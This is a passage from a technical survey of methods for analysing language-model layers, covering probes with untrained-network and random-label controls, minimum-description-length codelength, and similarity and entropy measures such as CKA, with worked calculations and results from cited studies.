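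Fixed word vectors are therefore a better test of whether a layer contains more than word identity. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) uses a stricter version, training its probe on BERT's learned token embeddings, which also contain what the model learned about individual words during pretraining. Arora and colleagues' results suggest where a layer should outperform fixed random vectors. They split each validation set in half by the complexity of its language, the ambiguity of its words or the number of words missing from the training data. In 19 of 21 comparisons, BERT's lead was larger on the half with more of that property.

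## Running the same probe on all three conditions

With both controls built, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the pretrained encoder, the untrained twin and the random tensors. But a probe has its own training data and settings, and either can favour one condition. A fair comparison goes roughly like this:

1. Divide the labelled sentences once into training, development and test sets, and use that division for every layer and condition.
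2. Use one family of probes, named in advance.
3. Tune the probe again for each layer and condition, searching the same range of settings each time.
4. Probe each layer separately, including layer 0.
5. Report the raw scores next to the context gain and the training difference.

How the data is divided into training and test sets determines how much a probe can gain by remembering words. In ordinary text, most test words also occur in the training sentences. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* prevents memorisation from helping by keeping each target word in only one set. Each of its tasks has 2,000 training, 200 development and 200 test examples. Both kinds of division are legitimate, but scores from one are not comparable with scores from the other.

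Tuning has to start afresh because the twin's vectors may differ in scale from the pretrained encoder's, and a learning rate that suits one network can be poor for the other. The search should also be equally thorough for each. *No Training Required* found that the echo state network did best on most tasks among several types of random sentence encoder, and suggests that this was mainly because it had more settings to tune.

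Many studies train a single probe on a weighted mix of all layers and use the learned weights to judge where the information is. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) show that these weights can mislead because they also depend on vector length. XLNet's layer 0 vectors are much shorter than those of other layers, so the probe gives layer 0 a large weight to compensate, regardless of the information it contains. BERT's layers have similar vector lengths, but an untrained copy of BERT has its own pattern of lengths, so the weights learned for the two models may not be comparable.

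Writing S(ℓ) for the score at layer ℓ and G(ℓ) = S(ℓ) − S(0) for the context gain, the training difference splits into two parts:

S_pre(ℓ) − S_twin(ℓ) = [S_pre(0) − S_twin(0)] + [G_pre(ℓ) − G_twin(ℓ)]

The first bracket is the difference between the embeddings, and the second is the difference in what the layers add to them. If the untrained twin keeps the trained embeddings, the first bracket is zero. Random tensors of the same width score about the same at every layer, so their context gain is close to zero.

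### Random recurrent networks and the amount of probe data

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* was an influential early study to use an untrained control. It compared how much grammar a recurrent network learns from language modelling, translation, predicting neighbouring sentences and copying the input. The control was an untrained network with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The probe, a neural network with one hidden layer, predicted each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it.

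When the probe learned from all the labelled sentences, about 40,000, the untrained network was 3 points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the sentences, it fell below every trained network and even below a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data, which gets 62.3% of supertags right at that size. With the same reduction in data, the best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

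The researchers suggested that with plenty of data, the probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. If so, those neighbours must be easy to identify from the untrained network's vectors. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. The probes did better on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones. The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore can't come from better information about the neighbouring words.

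The size of the training difference depends on how many labelled sentences the probe gets, and no particular number is the right one. It is therefore safest to repeat the comparison with several amounts of data, such as 1%, 10% and 100% of the labelled sentences.

*No Training Required* applied the idea to vectors for whole sentences. It kept pretrained word vectors and combined them with a random matrix, a random LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) or an echo state network, which is a random recurrent network in which the influence of earlier words fades. On ten tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs. It averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train but was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors.

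Width accounted for part of the random encoders' success. Pooling the word vectors directly gives 300 numbers per sentence, and a classifier trained on them identified the type of 81.5% of questions. Multiplying each word vector by a random matrix first, to get 4,096 numbers, raised this to 88.8%. An untrained copy of a pretrained encoder has the same width, but researchers comparing encoders of different designs have to match the width as well as the classifier and its settings.

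### Random labels as a second control

The probe on the untrained encoder uses the same labels as the probe on the pretrained one. Hewitt and Liang's control task instead keeps the network and replaces the labels, giving each word type one fixed random tag drawn in proportion to how common the real tags are. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

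| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large neural probes can also memorise nearly all the random tags. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reduce this memorisation, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did. Researchers can therefore make neural probes much smaller than is common with hardly any loss of accuracy.

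A large probe can also combine cues in ways that may not reflect how the network represents grammar. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the neural probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got it right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural probe combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun".

For dependencies, the control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words using one learned matrix, got 79.9% of real dependencies and 84.2% of random ones right on the untrained network. It got 89.7% and 83.0% on ELMo's first layer, and 84.5% and 78.3% on its second. Accuracy on real dependencies alone was enough to distinguish trained from untrained layers, which it was not for parts of speech.

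A layer's selectivity can rise because the layer encodes less about word identity, even if it encodes no more about grammar, so the results should include accuracy on both the grammar task and the control task. The control task's training and test sets also need to share words, because a probe can't predict the random tags of words that weren't in its training set better than chance.

### Counting the probe's cost in bits

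Using a smaller probe or a smaller training set increases the difference between trained and untrained networks, but the experimenter has to choose these sizes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* replaces accuracy with codelength, which accounts for how hard the probe is to learn.

The measure starts from two people who both have a layer's vectors, while only one of them, the sender, has the labels. If they shared a trained probe, the sender could transmit each label for as many bits as the probe's loss on it, which is the same loss that defines usable information. For labels y with vectors x and a probe p, the total is:

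L = −Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

But the receiver does not have the probe, since training it requires the labels. A complete code has to include the bits needed to communicate the probe, and the paper gives two ways to do this.

The online code never transmits the probe. The sender transmits the first block of labels with no model at all, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both people then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses this probe to encode the second block. They retrain on the two blocks together, and so on until the end:

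L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and p_i is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. In the paper's experiments, the blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to 50% and 100% of the data.

A hypothetical example has 1,000 labels with two equally common values, split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. On the pretrained layer, the probe's average loss per label on the next three blocks is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, so they take 50, 60 and 120 bits, for a total of 330. On the twin, the losses are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 bits, and the total is 430. The two probes have the same loss on the last block, so they could well have the same final accuracy, but encoding the labels takes 100 more bits with the twin because its probe learned more slowly. Online codelength combines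 results from several amounts of training data into one number.

The variational code transmits the probe's weights explicitly. The two people agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Sending m weights θ, each to a precision of ε, would cost about −log₂(α(θ) εᵐ) bits, and every extra decimal place would add 3.3 bits per weight. This is wasteful for weights that barely affect the predictions. Training therefore finds a distribution β over the weights, which is wide for a weight that can vary freely and narrow for one that has to be exact:

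L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β [Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)]

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits needed to encode the probe. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, encoding the weight takes 2.6 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.01 it takes 5.9 bits, and if β equals the prior it takes none. The paper's prior is different and encourages the probe to drop whole neurons.

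Codelength can distinguish real tags from random ones when accuracy is misleading. At ELMo's layer 0, a neural probe got 93.7% of real tags right and 96.3% of random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. The online codelength was 173 kbits (thousands of bits) for the real tags and 302 kbits for the random ones, which correctly indicates that the layer encodes the real tags better. On layer 1, the variational method cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

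Codelength was also more stable. Changing only the random seed could change which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code. The online code is easier to use than the variational code because it works with an ordinary probe instead of requiring a special one.

### How much context gain does a random network reach?

The paper then compared trained ELMo with a twin on seven tasks. ELMo is a recurrent network, and the twin keeps its trained embeddings, so both networks have the same layer 0. These are the results at layer 1 for parts of speech and for constituents, where the probe has to name the type of a phrase, such as a noun phrase:

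| Task and measure | Layer 0 | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech: accuracy | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Parts of speech: online code | 462 kbits | 294 kbits | 192 kbits |
| Parts of speech: variational code | 483 kbits | 273 kbits | 209 kbits |
| Constituents: accuracy | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Constituents: online code | 1,149 kbits | 1,081 kbits | 570 kbits |
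| Constituents: variational code | 1,181 kbits | 877 kbits | 603 kbits |

For parts of speech, trained ELMo gains 6.5 points of accuracy over layer 0 and the random network gains 4.4, or 68% as much. By online code, ELMo saves 270 kbits and the random network saves 168, or 62%. For constituents, the random network's share of ELMo's gain from context depends on the measure. It is 16% by accuracy, 12% by online code and 53% by variational code.

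The two codes are supposed to estimate the same quantity, and the paper reports that their results agree. On the trained layer they nearly do, differing by only 33 kbits for constituents, but on the random layer the online code is 204 kbits longer. This may be because a probe on random layers needs a lot of data before it predicts well, and the online code includes the extra bits from its poor early predictions. But the two methods also train the probe differently. The ordinary probe uses dropout, while the variational one doesn't and trains for at least 200 passes over the data, so it is hard to tell which factor matters more.

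The paper concludes that the random network's gain from context is "at least twice smaller" than the trained one's. It bases this on compression ratios, which divide the number of bits needed to send every label without a model by the codelength. The next table gives the random network's context gain as a percentage of the trained network's in each unit, again at layer 1. For the claim to hold, this percentage must be 50% or less.

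| Task | Accuracy | Online, kbits | Variational, kbits | Online, ratio | Variational, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 68% | 62% | 77% | 41% | 59% |
| Constituents | 16% | 12% | 53% | 6% | 36% |
| Dependencies | 72% | 68% | 71% | 47% | 54% |
| Named entities | 44% | 38% | 46% | 30% | 36% |
| Semantic roles | 31% | 9% | 57% | 5% | 42% |
| Coreference | 27% | −56% | 41% | −50% | 36% |
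| Relations between nouns | 69% | 58% | 51% | 43% | 43% |

The claim holds for every task when measured by the online compression ratio. When measured in kbits, it fails for three tasks with the online code and for five with the variational code, two of them only narrowly. At layer 2, it fails for dependencies even by the online compression ratio, where the share is 58%.

Ratios make the random network's share look smaller because the same saving raises the ratio more when the code is already short. For parts of speech, going from layer 0 to random layers saves 168 kbits and raises the online ratio by 14, while going from random to trained layers saves only 102 kbits but raises it by 20. Ratios are useful for comparing datasets of different sizes, but bits are a better unit for shares because they add up.

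Coreference, where the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing, is the hardest case to interpret. The online code is longer for the random layers than for layer 0, at 65 kbits against 60, so the share is negative. The variational code, however, is shorter for the random layers than for layer 0. At layer 2, the random network's variational code is even shorter than the trained network's, at 54.3 kbits against 56.8, although the trained network is more accurate, at 92.2% against 90.4%.

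A claim such as "training accounts for a third of the context gain" therefore means little without the unit, the code and the layer. It is better to report the three scores themselves, measured by accuracy and by at least one code.

ELMo's high share for parts of speech probably does not carry over to BERT either. A random recurrent network passes on enough information about neighbouring words for a probe to use, whereas attention in an untrained transformer adds only a weak average of the sentence. The version of multilingual BERT with trained embeddings but untrained layers had a negative context gain on word-form tasks.

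### Pretrained and untrained transformer encoders

Fayyaz and colleagues measured online codelength at each layer of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, an encoder that learns to spot replaced words. In all three, compression was low at the bottom, peaked in the middle layers and fell again near the top. They summarised each curve by its centre of gravity, which is the average layer number weighted by the compression c(ℓ) at each layer:

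centre = Σ ℓ c(ℓ) / Σ c(ℓ)

XLNet's centre was lower than BERT's, and ELECTRA's was higher. These centres are hard to interpret without untrained twins, because a twin with equal compression at all 13 layers (0 to 12) would still have a centre of 6.

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, compared probe accuracy layer by layer in BERT-base and in an untrained version with all weights random. For each sentence, their probe used only the vector of the special token that opens every BERT input. *No Training Required* had used the same ten tasks, so its random LSTM is a useful comparison, although it had trained word vectors, represented each sentence with 4,096 numbers and combined words differently.

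| Task | Best layer of pretrained BERT | Pretrained score there | Untrained BERT, same layer | Training difference at layer 12 | Random LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six ranges | 3 | 96.2 | 92.3 | −21.4 | 72.8 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 4 | 69.8 | 0.2 | 49.0 | 94.1 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 6 | 41.3 | 28.3 | 6.9 | 35.6 |
| Top-level phrases, in order | 7 | 84.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 76.2 |
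| Two neighbouring words swapped? | 9 | 87.0 | 49.9 | 36.4 | 55.2 |
| Tense of the main verb | 9 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 27.7 | 86.6 |
| Subject singular or plural | 6 | 88.1 | 66.2 | 20.2 | 84.0 |
| Object singular or plural | 7 | 82.2 | 61.1 | 18.4 | 79.5 |
| One word replaced? | 12 | 65.2 | 49.9 | 15.3 | 49.7 |
| Two clauses swapped? | 9 | 78.7 | 49.8 | 25.4 | 63.1 |

The untrained model did clearly better on one task, sentence length. It scored between 90.9% and 92.5% at every layer, while the pretrained model fell from 96.2% at layer 3 to 69.5% at layer 12 and scored lower than the untrained model from layer 6 upwards. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes BERT store more complex information and, in exchange, lose some information about simple properties such as sentence length.

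Several of the untrained scores fit the earlier arithmetic, in which attention adds roughly an average of the sentence. A probe can judge sentence length from that average, but it detects swapped words no better than chance. A random LSTM, which reads the words in order, scores slightly higher on swapped words, at 55.2%.

The result for word content depends heavily on which vector the probe reads. At the opening token, untrained BERT never scores above 0.5%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 words. But its other positions still contain the words, and a probe that read an average of all positions would probably find many of them. The 69.6-point difference at layer 4 mostly shows that training made BERT collect information about words at the opening token. At layer 0, that token has the same vector in every sentence, so any score above guessing at a higher layer is context gain.

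The choice of control also affects how much training seems to add for tense. Pretrained BERT is 28 points ahead of an untrained BERT at layer 9, but only 3.4 points ahead of the random LSTM. The LSTM's trained word vectors probably explain much of this difference, since a verb's form usually shows its tense.

The layer with the best raw score does not always have the largest training difference. For top-level phrases, pretrained BERT peaks at layer 7, but the untrained model falls steadily from about 55% in the lowest layers to 39.3% at layer 12. The training difference is therefore largest at layers 9 and 10. In random ELMo, however, layers 1 and 2 gave almost identical results on every task. Subtracting one layer's untrained score from the pretrained score at every layer would have worked for ELMo but given wrong differences for BERT.

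*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* found the same pattern in XLM-RoBERTa as in multilingual BERT, again with a probe on a mix of layers. XLM-RoBERTa averaged 91.8% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a version with trained embeddings and random weights elsewhere, 70.1% for a fully random version and 41.0% for always choosing the most common label.

A fully random model scores 29 points above always guessing the most common label, even though the test words never occur in training, probably because the probe can use word endings. The tokeniser splits the target words into about three pieces on average, and the probe nearly always reads the last piece. Many different words share the same last piece, so the probe can learn which endings go with which labels.

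The same study trained a small recurrent network from scratch on the spelling of each task's 2,000 training sentences. The network averaged 85.0%, far above either twin. Multilingual BERT is 23.4 points ahead of its fully random twin but only 5.4 points ahead of this network. The two baselines measure different things, because the small network learned its own vectors from the labels. Still, the 23.4-point gap is a poor guide to how much pretraining helps someone who has 2,000 labelled sentences.

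In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) did not train a probe. They masked one word in a sentence and recorded BERT's vector at that position, then masked a second word as well and recorded the vector again. The distance between the two vectors measures how much the second word influences the prediction of the first. A standard parsing algorithm then built a tree for each sentence from these influences and the correct root.

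On 1,000 English sentences, the trees from pretrained BERT attached 41.7% of words to the right head, compared with 10.2% for a randomly initialised BERT and 35.0% for a rule that always picks the next word as the head. Pretrained BERT therefore scored 31.5 points above the untrained model but only 6.7 above the rule. On newspaper sentences of up to ten words, the three scores were 58.6%, 16.9% and 49.5%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the relations BERT has learned are mostly simple and local. When they ignored which of two linked words was the head, BERT's lead over the rule on the 1,000 sentences grew to 12.2 points, partly because its trees sometimes had a different but defensible head, such as "on" instead of "Sunday" in "on Sunday".

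## Comparing layers without labels: similarity and entropy

Some measures describe the geometry of a layer without labels or a probe. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs, so it can compare a pretrained layer directly with the same layer in an untrained version of the model. Matrix entropy measures how widely a layer's vectors spread out. Both measures need controls, because noise can score high on either and a few very large values can determine the result.

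### What CKA compares

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from two matrices X and Y, with one row per input and one column per dimension. After subtracting each column's mean, they calculate the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives a table K = XXᵀ for one network and a table L = YYᵀ for the other. Linear CKA measures how well the two tables match:

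CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. The networks can have different widths, because both tables have one row and one column per input.

The score does not change if all the vectors of a layer are rotated or reflected, multiplied by the same number, or shifted by the same vector. It does change if only some directions are stretched, and Kornblith and colleagues argue that a good measure should be sensitive to this. A measure that stayed the same under every invertible linear transformation would give the same score to practically any representation with at least as many dimensions as inputs. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, has this weakness. With 768 sentences or fewer, it would give a layer of BERT-base the same score as noise of the same width.

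Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional image networks from different random weights and used similarity measures to find each layer's closest match in another network. The closest match was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression and at most 15.1% with the CCA-based measures. In transformer encoders, all the measures passed this test, with small differences between them. Image networks trained on two related sets of photographs had early layers that were similar to each other and much less similar to those of untrained networks.

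### Why unrelated noise scores above zero

Suppose X and Y are independent random tensors, each with n rows of d standard normal numbers. Leaving out the centring for now, each diagonal entry K_ii is the squared length of a row and averages d, while the other entries average zero. The numerator of CKA therefore averages nd², and all of it comes from the diagonals, which compare each input with itself. In the denominator, the sum of K_ij² averages nd(n + d + 1). Dividing the two gives:

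CKA of noise ≈ d / (n + d + 1)

Centring changes the denominator to n + d, which makes almost no difference. At BERT-base's width of 768, the floor is 0.43 with 1,000 inputs and 0.07 with 10,000. At BERT-large's width of 1,024, it is 0.51 with 1,000 inputs, so the larger model would look more similar to anything it was compared with.

Real layers usually have a lower floor than this, because their vectors vary mostly along a limited number of directions. If a researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that each input in X is paired with a random input in Y, the average score over all possible shufflings is exactly:

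average CKA after shuffling = √(P_X × P_Y) / (n − 1)

P is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a layer uses. (It is the same quantity as the document dimension d_C in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*.) For 1,000 rows of standard normal noise, P is about 434, which again gives a floor of 0.43. For two layers that each use about 20 directions, the floor is 0.02. Comparing against noise that matches only a layer's shape can therefore make a real similarity look like chance. A pretrained layer and its untrained twin can also have different floors.

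One remedy is to remove the diagonals. The numerator of CKA, divided by (n − 1)², is an estimate of a quantity called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Kornblith and colleagues mention an unbiased estimator from 2007, which starts from the uncentred tables, sets their diagonals to zero and then corrects for the means:

HSIC = [Σ K_ij L_ij + (Σ K_ij)(Σ L_ij) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ k_i l_i / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

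Here k_i and l_i are the sums of row i in the two tables. Using this estimator for the numerator and both parts of the denominator gives a debiased CKA. It stays close to zero for unrelated data at any width, and it can be slightly negative.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Shuffling also provides a correction that works for any similarity measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use this procedure:

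1. Calculate the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network and calculate the score again, 200 times in all.
3. Sort the 201 scores and take the 11th largest as a threshold τ. Unrelated representations exceed it at most 5% of the time.
4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.27. In their tests, the calibrated CKA closely matched the debiased version.

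Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates scores further. Two copies of BERT-base have 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of layers, counting layer 0, and the highest of 169 chance scores will be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrate the maximum itself. They apply the same shuffling to every layer of one network, record the highest score over all pairs, and repeat this to set the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated results for deep networks.

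They applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a well-known claim that models of different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of a decoder-only language model and an image encoder on 1,024 images with matching texts. Some models had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, and at that ratio the floor for standard normal noise is 0.89.

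| Measure | Correlation with the language model's ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two sets of vectors after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. The last measure is the fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. With n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is 10/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, regardless of the layer's width.

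The evidence still supports the claim that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours. They do not seem to agree on the distances, because a version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears, but a correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so "much weaker" may be a better description.

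With token vectors, the researcher should shuffle whole sentences or use one vector per sentence. The threshold's guarantee assumes that any input could have been paired with any other, but tokens from the same sentence resemble each other.

### Similarity that comes from the input

Two networks can have a calibrated score above zero without having learned anything in common. Inputs that start out alike tend to stay alike in any network, at least in the lower layers, so two networks that process the same inputs can have similar tables K and L without any training. Shuffling removes both this similarity from the inputs and any learned similarity, so it does not separate one from the other.

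Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, show how large the effect can be. They made two effectively random networks by adding large amounts of random noise to the weights of a trained image network, ResNet-18. In the first layer, these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the original network and a version fine-tuned on another set of photographs had a CKA of only 0.95. This demonstration used 20 images, so part of the 0.99 may be due to the small sample.

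Their remedy is to calculate a third table, K⁰, from the inputs themselves and subtract as much of it as possible from each network's table:

corrected K = K − aK⁰, where a = Σ K_ij K⁰_ij / Σ (K⁰_ij)²

They then remove any negative eigenvalues created by the subtraction, rescale the result and calculate CKA as usual. The score fell from 0.99 to 0.43 for the random networks and from 0.95 to 0.72 for the trained ones, so the trained networks now score higher.

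They also tested whether the correction helps detect trained networks. They trained 50 ResNets on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and compared each with a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. A pair counted as detected if its similarity was significantly higher than the similarities between random networks. They made the random networks by adding noise to the ImageNet weights or by shuffling the weights within each layer.

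| Block of the network | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In block 3, ordinary CKA detected every pair or none, depending on how the random networks were made. The correction removed that dependence in the first four blocks but had almost no effect in the deeper ones. This may be because networks trained on different kinds of objects really differ there, or because the correction assumes a linear relationship between the input table and the layer's table, which becomes less plausible with depth.

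In one experiment, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a text encoder, on sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and measured how similar each fine-tuned model remained to the pretrained one. They expected more similarity for languages closer to English, as judged by how easily a classifier could tell the languages apart. The rank correlation with that ordering was −0.36 for CKA and 0.92 for corrected CKA. This is limited evidence because the experiment covered only four languages, and every model had been pretrained.

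For BERT and a twin that keeps the trained embeddings, layer 0 is a natural choice for K⁰ because both networks share it. A fully random twin has a different layer 0, so K⁰ could instead be a table marking which tokens are the same word, which would remove the most obvious inherited similarity. Uncorrected scores are better for measuring how much structure the two networks share for any reason.

### How similar are two BERTs?

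The similarity between a pretrained encoder and its untrained twin is easier to judge alongside the similarity between two pretrained encoders. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared ten BERT-base models that differ only in their pretraining seed. They used CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's representation.

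According to projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of another BERT trained with a different seed than from any other layer of its own network. By this measure, changing the seed mattered more than a large change in depth. CKA gave a more intuitive result, with layer 7 closer to layer 7 of the other model than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. Procrustes distance separated layers once they were four or five apart.

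CKA did worst in a second test. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with those that account for the least variance. They noted when the altered layer became less similar to the original than the last layers of two models trained from different seeds are to each other, and how well a linear probe could still classify the sentiment of film reviews.

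| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe scored 80% on the intact layer, where guessing would score 50%. CKA did not detect a difference until only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

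Another way of writing CKA explains this:

CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / √(Σ λ_i² × Σ μ_j²)

The λ_i and u_i are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K, and the μ_j and v_j are those of L. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component. A component that both layers share has a weight proportional to the product of its variances in the two layers, so a component with ten times the variance in both layers gets a hundred times the weight.

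Ding and colleagues also checked how well each measure tracks differences in probe accuracy. Across layers and seeds, the rank correlation for sentiment was 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes distance and 0.83 for projection-weighted CCA. When they varied the seed and the number of deleted components, it was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA. A high CKA between BERT and its untrained counterpart would therefore be poor evidence that training changed little, because the differences could lie in smaller components. Adding Procrustes distance takes little extra work and would help detect some of the differences that CKA misses.

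### Canonical correlations in a speech encoder

Similarity measures can also compare a layer with something outside the network. *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) does this for wav2vec 2.0. The model's convolutional layers turn a sound wave into short frames, which then pass through 12 or 24 transformer layers. Its pretraining is similar to BERT's, except that the model must pick the correct masked segment from a set of alternatives.

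CCA finds a weighted sum of the dimensions in X and a weighted sum of the dimensions in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Pasad and colleagues used the projection-weighted average of these correlations to compare each layer with the output of the convolutional layers, with standard acoustic features and with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text that reflects word meaning. For speech sounds and word identity, they instead clustered the vectors and estimated mutual information.

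Similarity to the convolutional output first fell with depth and then rose again, as if the upper layers were reconstructing the input. Voita and colleagues had described the same two stages in a masked text model. The last two layers often broke this pattern, but not when the input was masked as in pretraining and the analysis covered only the masked segments. In the 12-layer model, information about speech sounds peaked around layers 6 and 7, and similarity to GloVe peaked around layers 7 and 8. In the larger model, information about speech sounds peaked twice, at layer 11 and at layers 18 and 19. The layers between those peaks contained the most information about words and their meaning.

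The study includes no randomly initialised wav2vec 2.0, so its curves show context gains, not training differences. This matters most for the initial fall in similarity to the input, because random attention would also cause a fall by mixing the frames. The later rise is harder to explain without training. It disappeared when the model was fine-tuned for speech recognition, which suggests that it depends on the training objective. Comparison with an untrained copy of the model could settle the question, as it did for the French speech encoder.

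CCA also has a floor. For two unrelated sets of vectors, the average squared correlation is about the larger width divided by n − 1. The comparison with GloVe used about 4,800 spoken words, so at a width of 768, pure noise would have an average squared correlation of 0.16 with the GloVe vectors, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.4. At the larger model's width of 1,024, these figures rise to 0.21 and about 0.46. They are for plain CCA, and the projection weighting may change them somewhat. The floor should be similar at every layer of one model, so it probably doesn't explain the shape of the curve, but it makes the curve's height hard to interpret and the two models hard to compare. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) extends the method to several speech encoders and checks it differently, by correlating each layer's score with its performance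 on practical tasks.

### Matrix entropy and the participation ratio

Matrix entropy needs only one set of vectors. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, calculate the table K for a layer, find its eigenvalues λ_i and divide each by their sum, so that the resulting shares p_i add up to 1. The entropy of order α is:

S_α = log(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy −Σ p_i log p_i, which they use in most of their experiments. For α = 2, it is the logarithm of the participation ratio:

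P = 1 / Σ p_i² = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

If one direction has half the variance and two others have a quarter each, P is 2.7.

Sample size affects these measures as well. For n standard normal vectors of width d, the sums used for CKA give:

P ≈ nd / (n + d + 1)

With 1,000 vectors of width 768, P is about 434, although the noise varies equally in all directions and so has a true dimension of 768. P is 713 with 10,000 vectors and 110 with the 128 tokens of a single passage. Layers are therefore comparable only if the researcher uses the same number of tokens for each.

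Noise also has close to the highest possible entropy for its shape, so high entropy does not by itself show that a layer contains much information about language. A layer that sorted all words into nouns and verbs along one high-variance direction would have low entropy, yet a linear probe would distinguish the two classes very well.

### Entropy by layer

Skean and colleagues measured "prompt entropy", the entropy of the token vectors within one text, on Wikipedia passages. They compared BERT-base with Pythia-410M, a decoder-only model, and with Mamba-370M, a state-space model, which processes text in order without attention. BERT's entropy stayed high at every layer. Pythia's dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a similar curve, high at both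 ends and low in between, in two newer decoder-only models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

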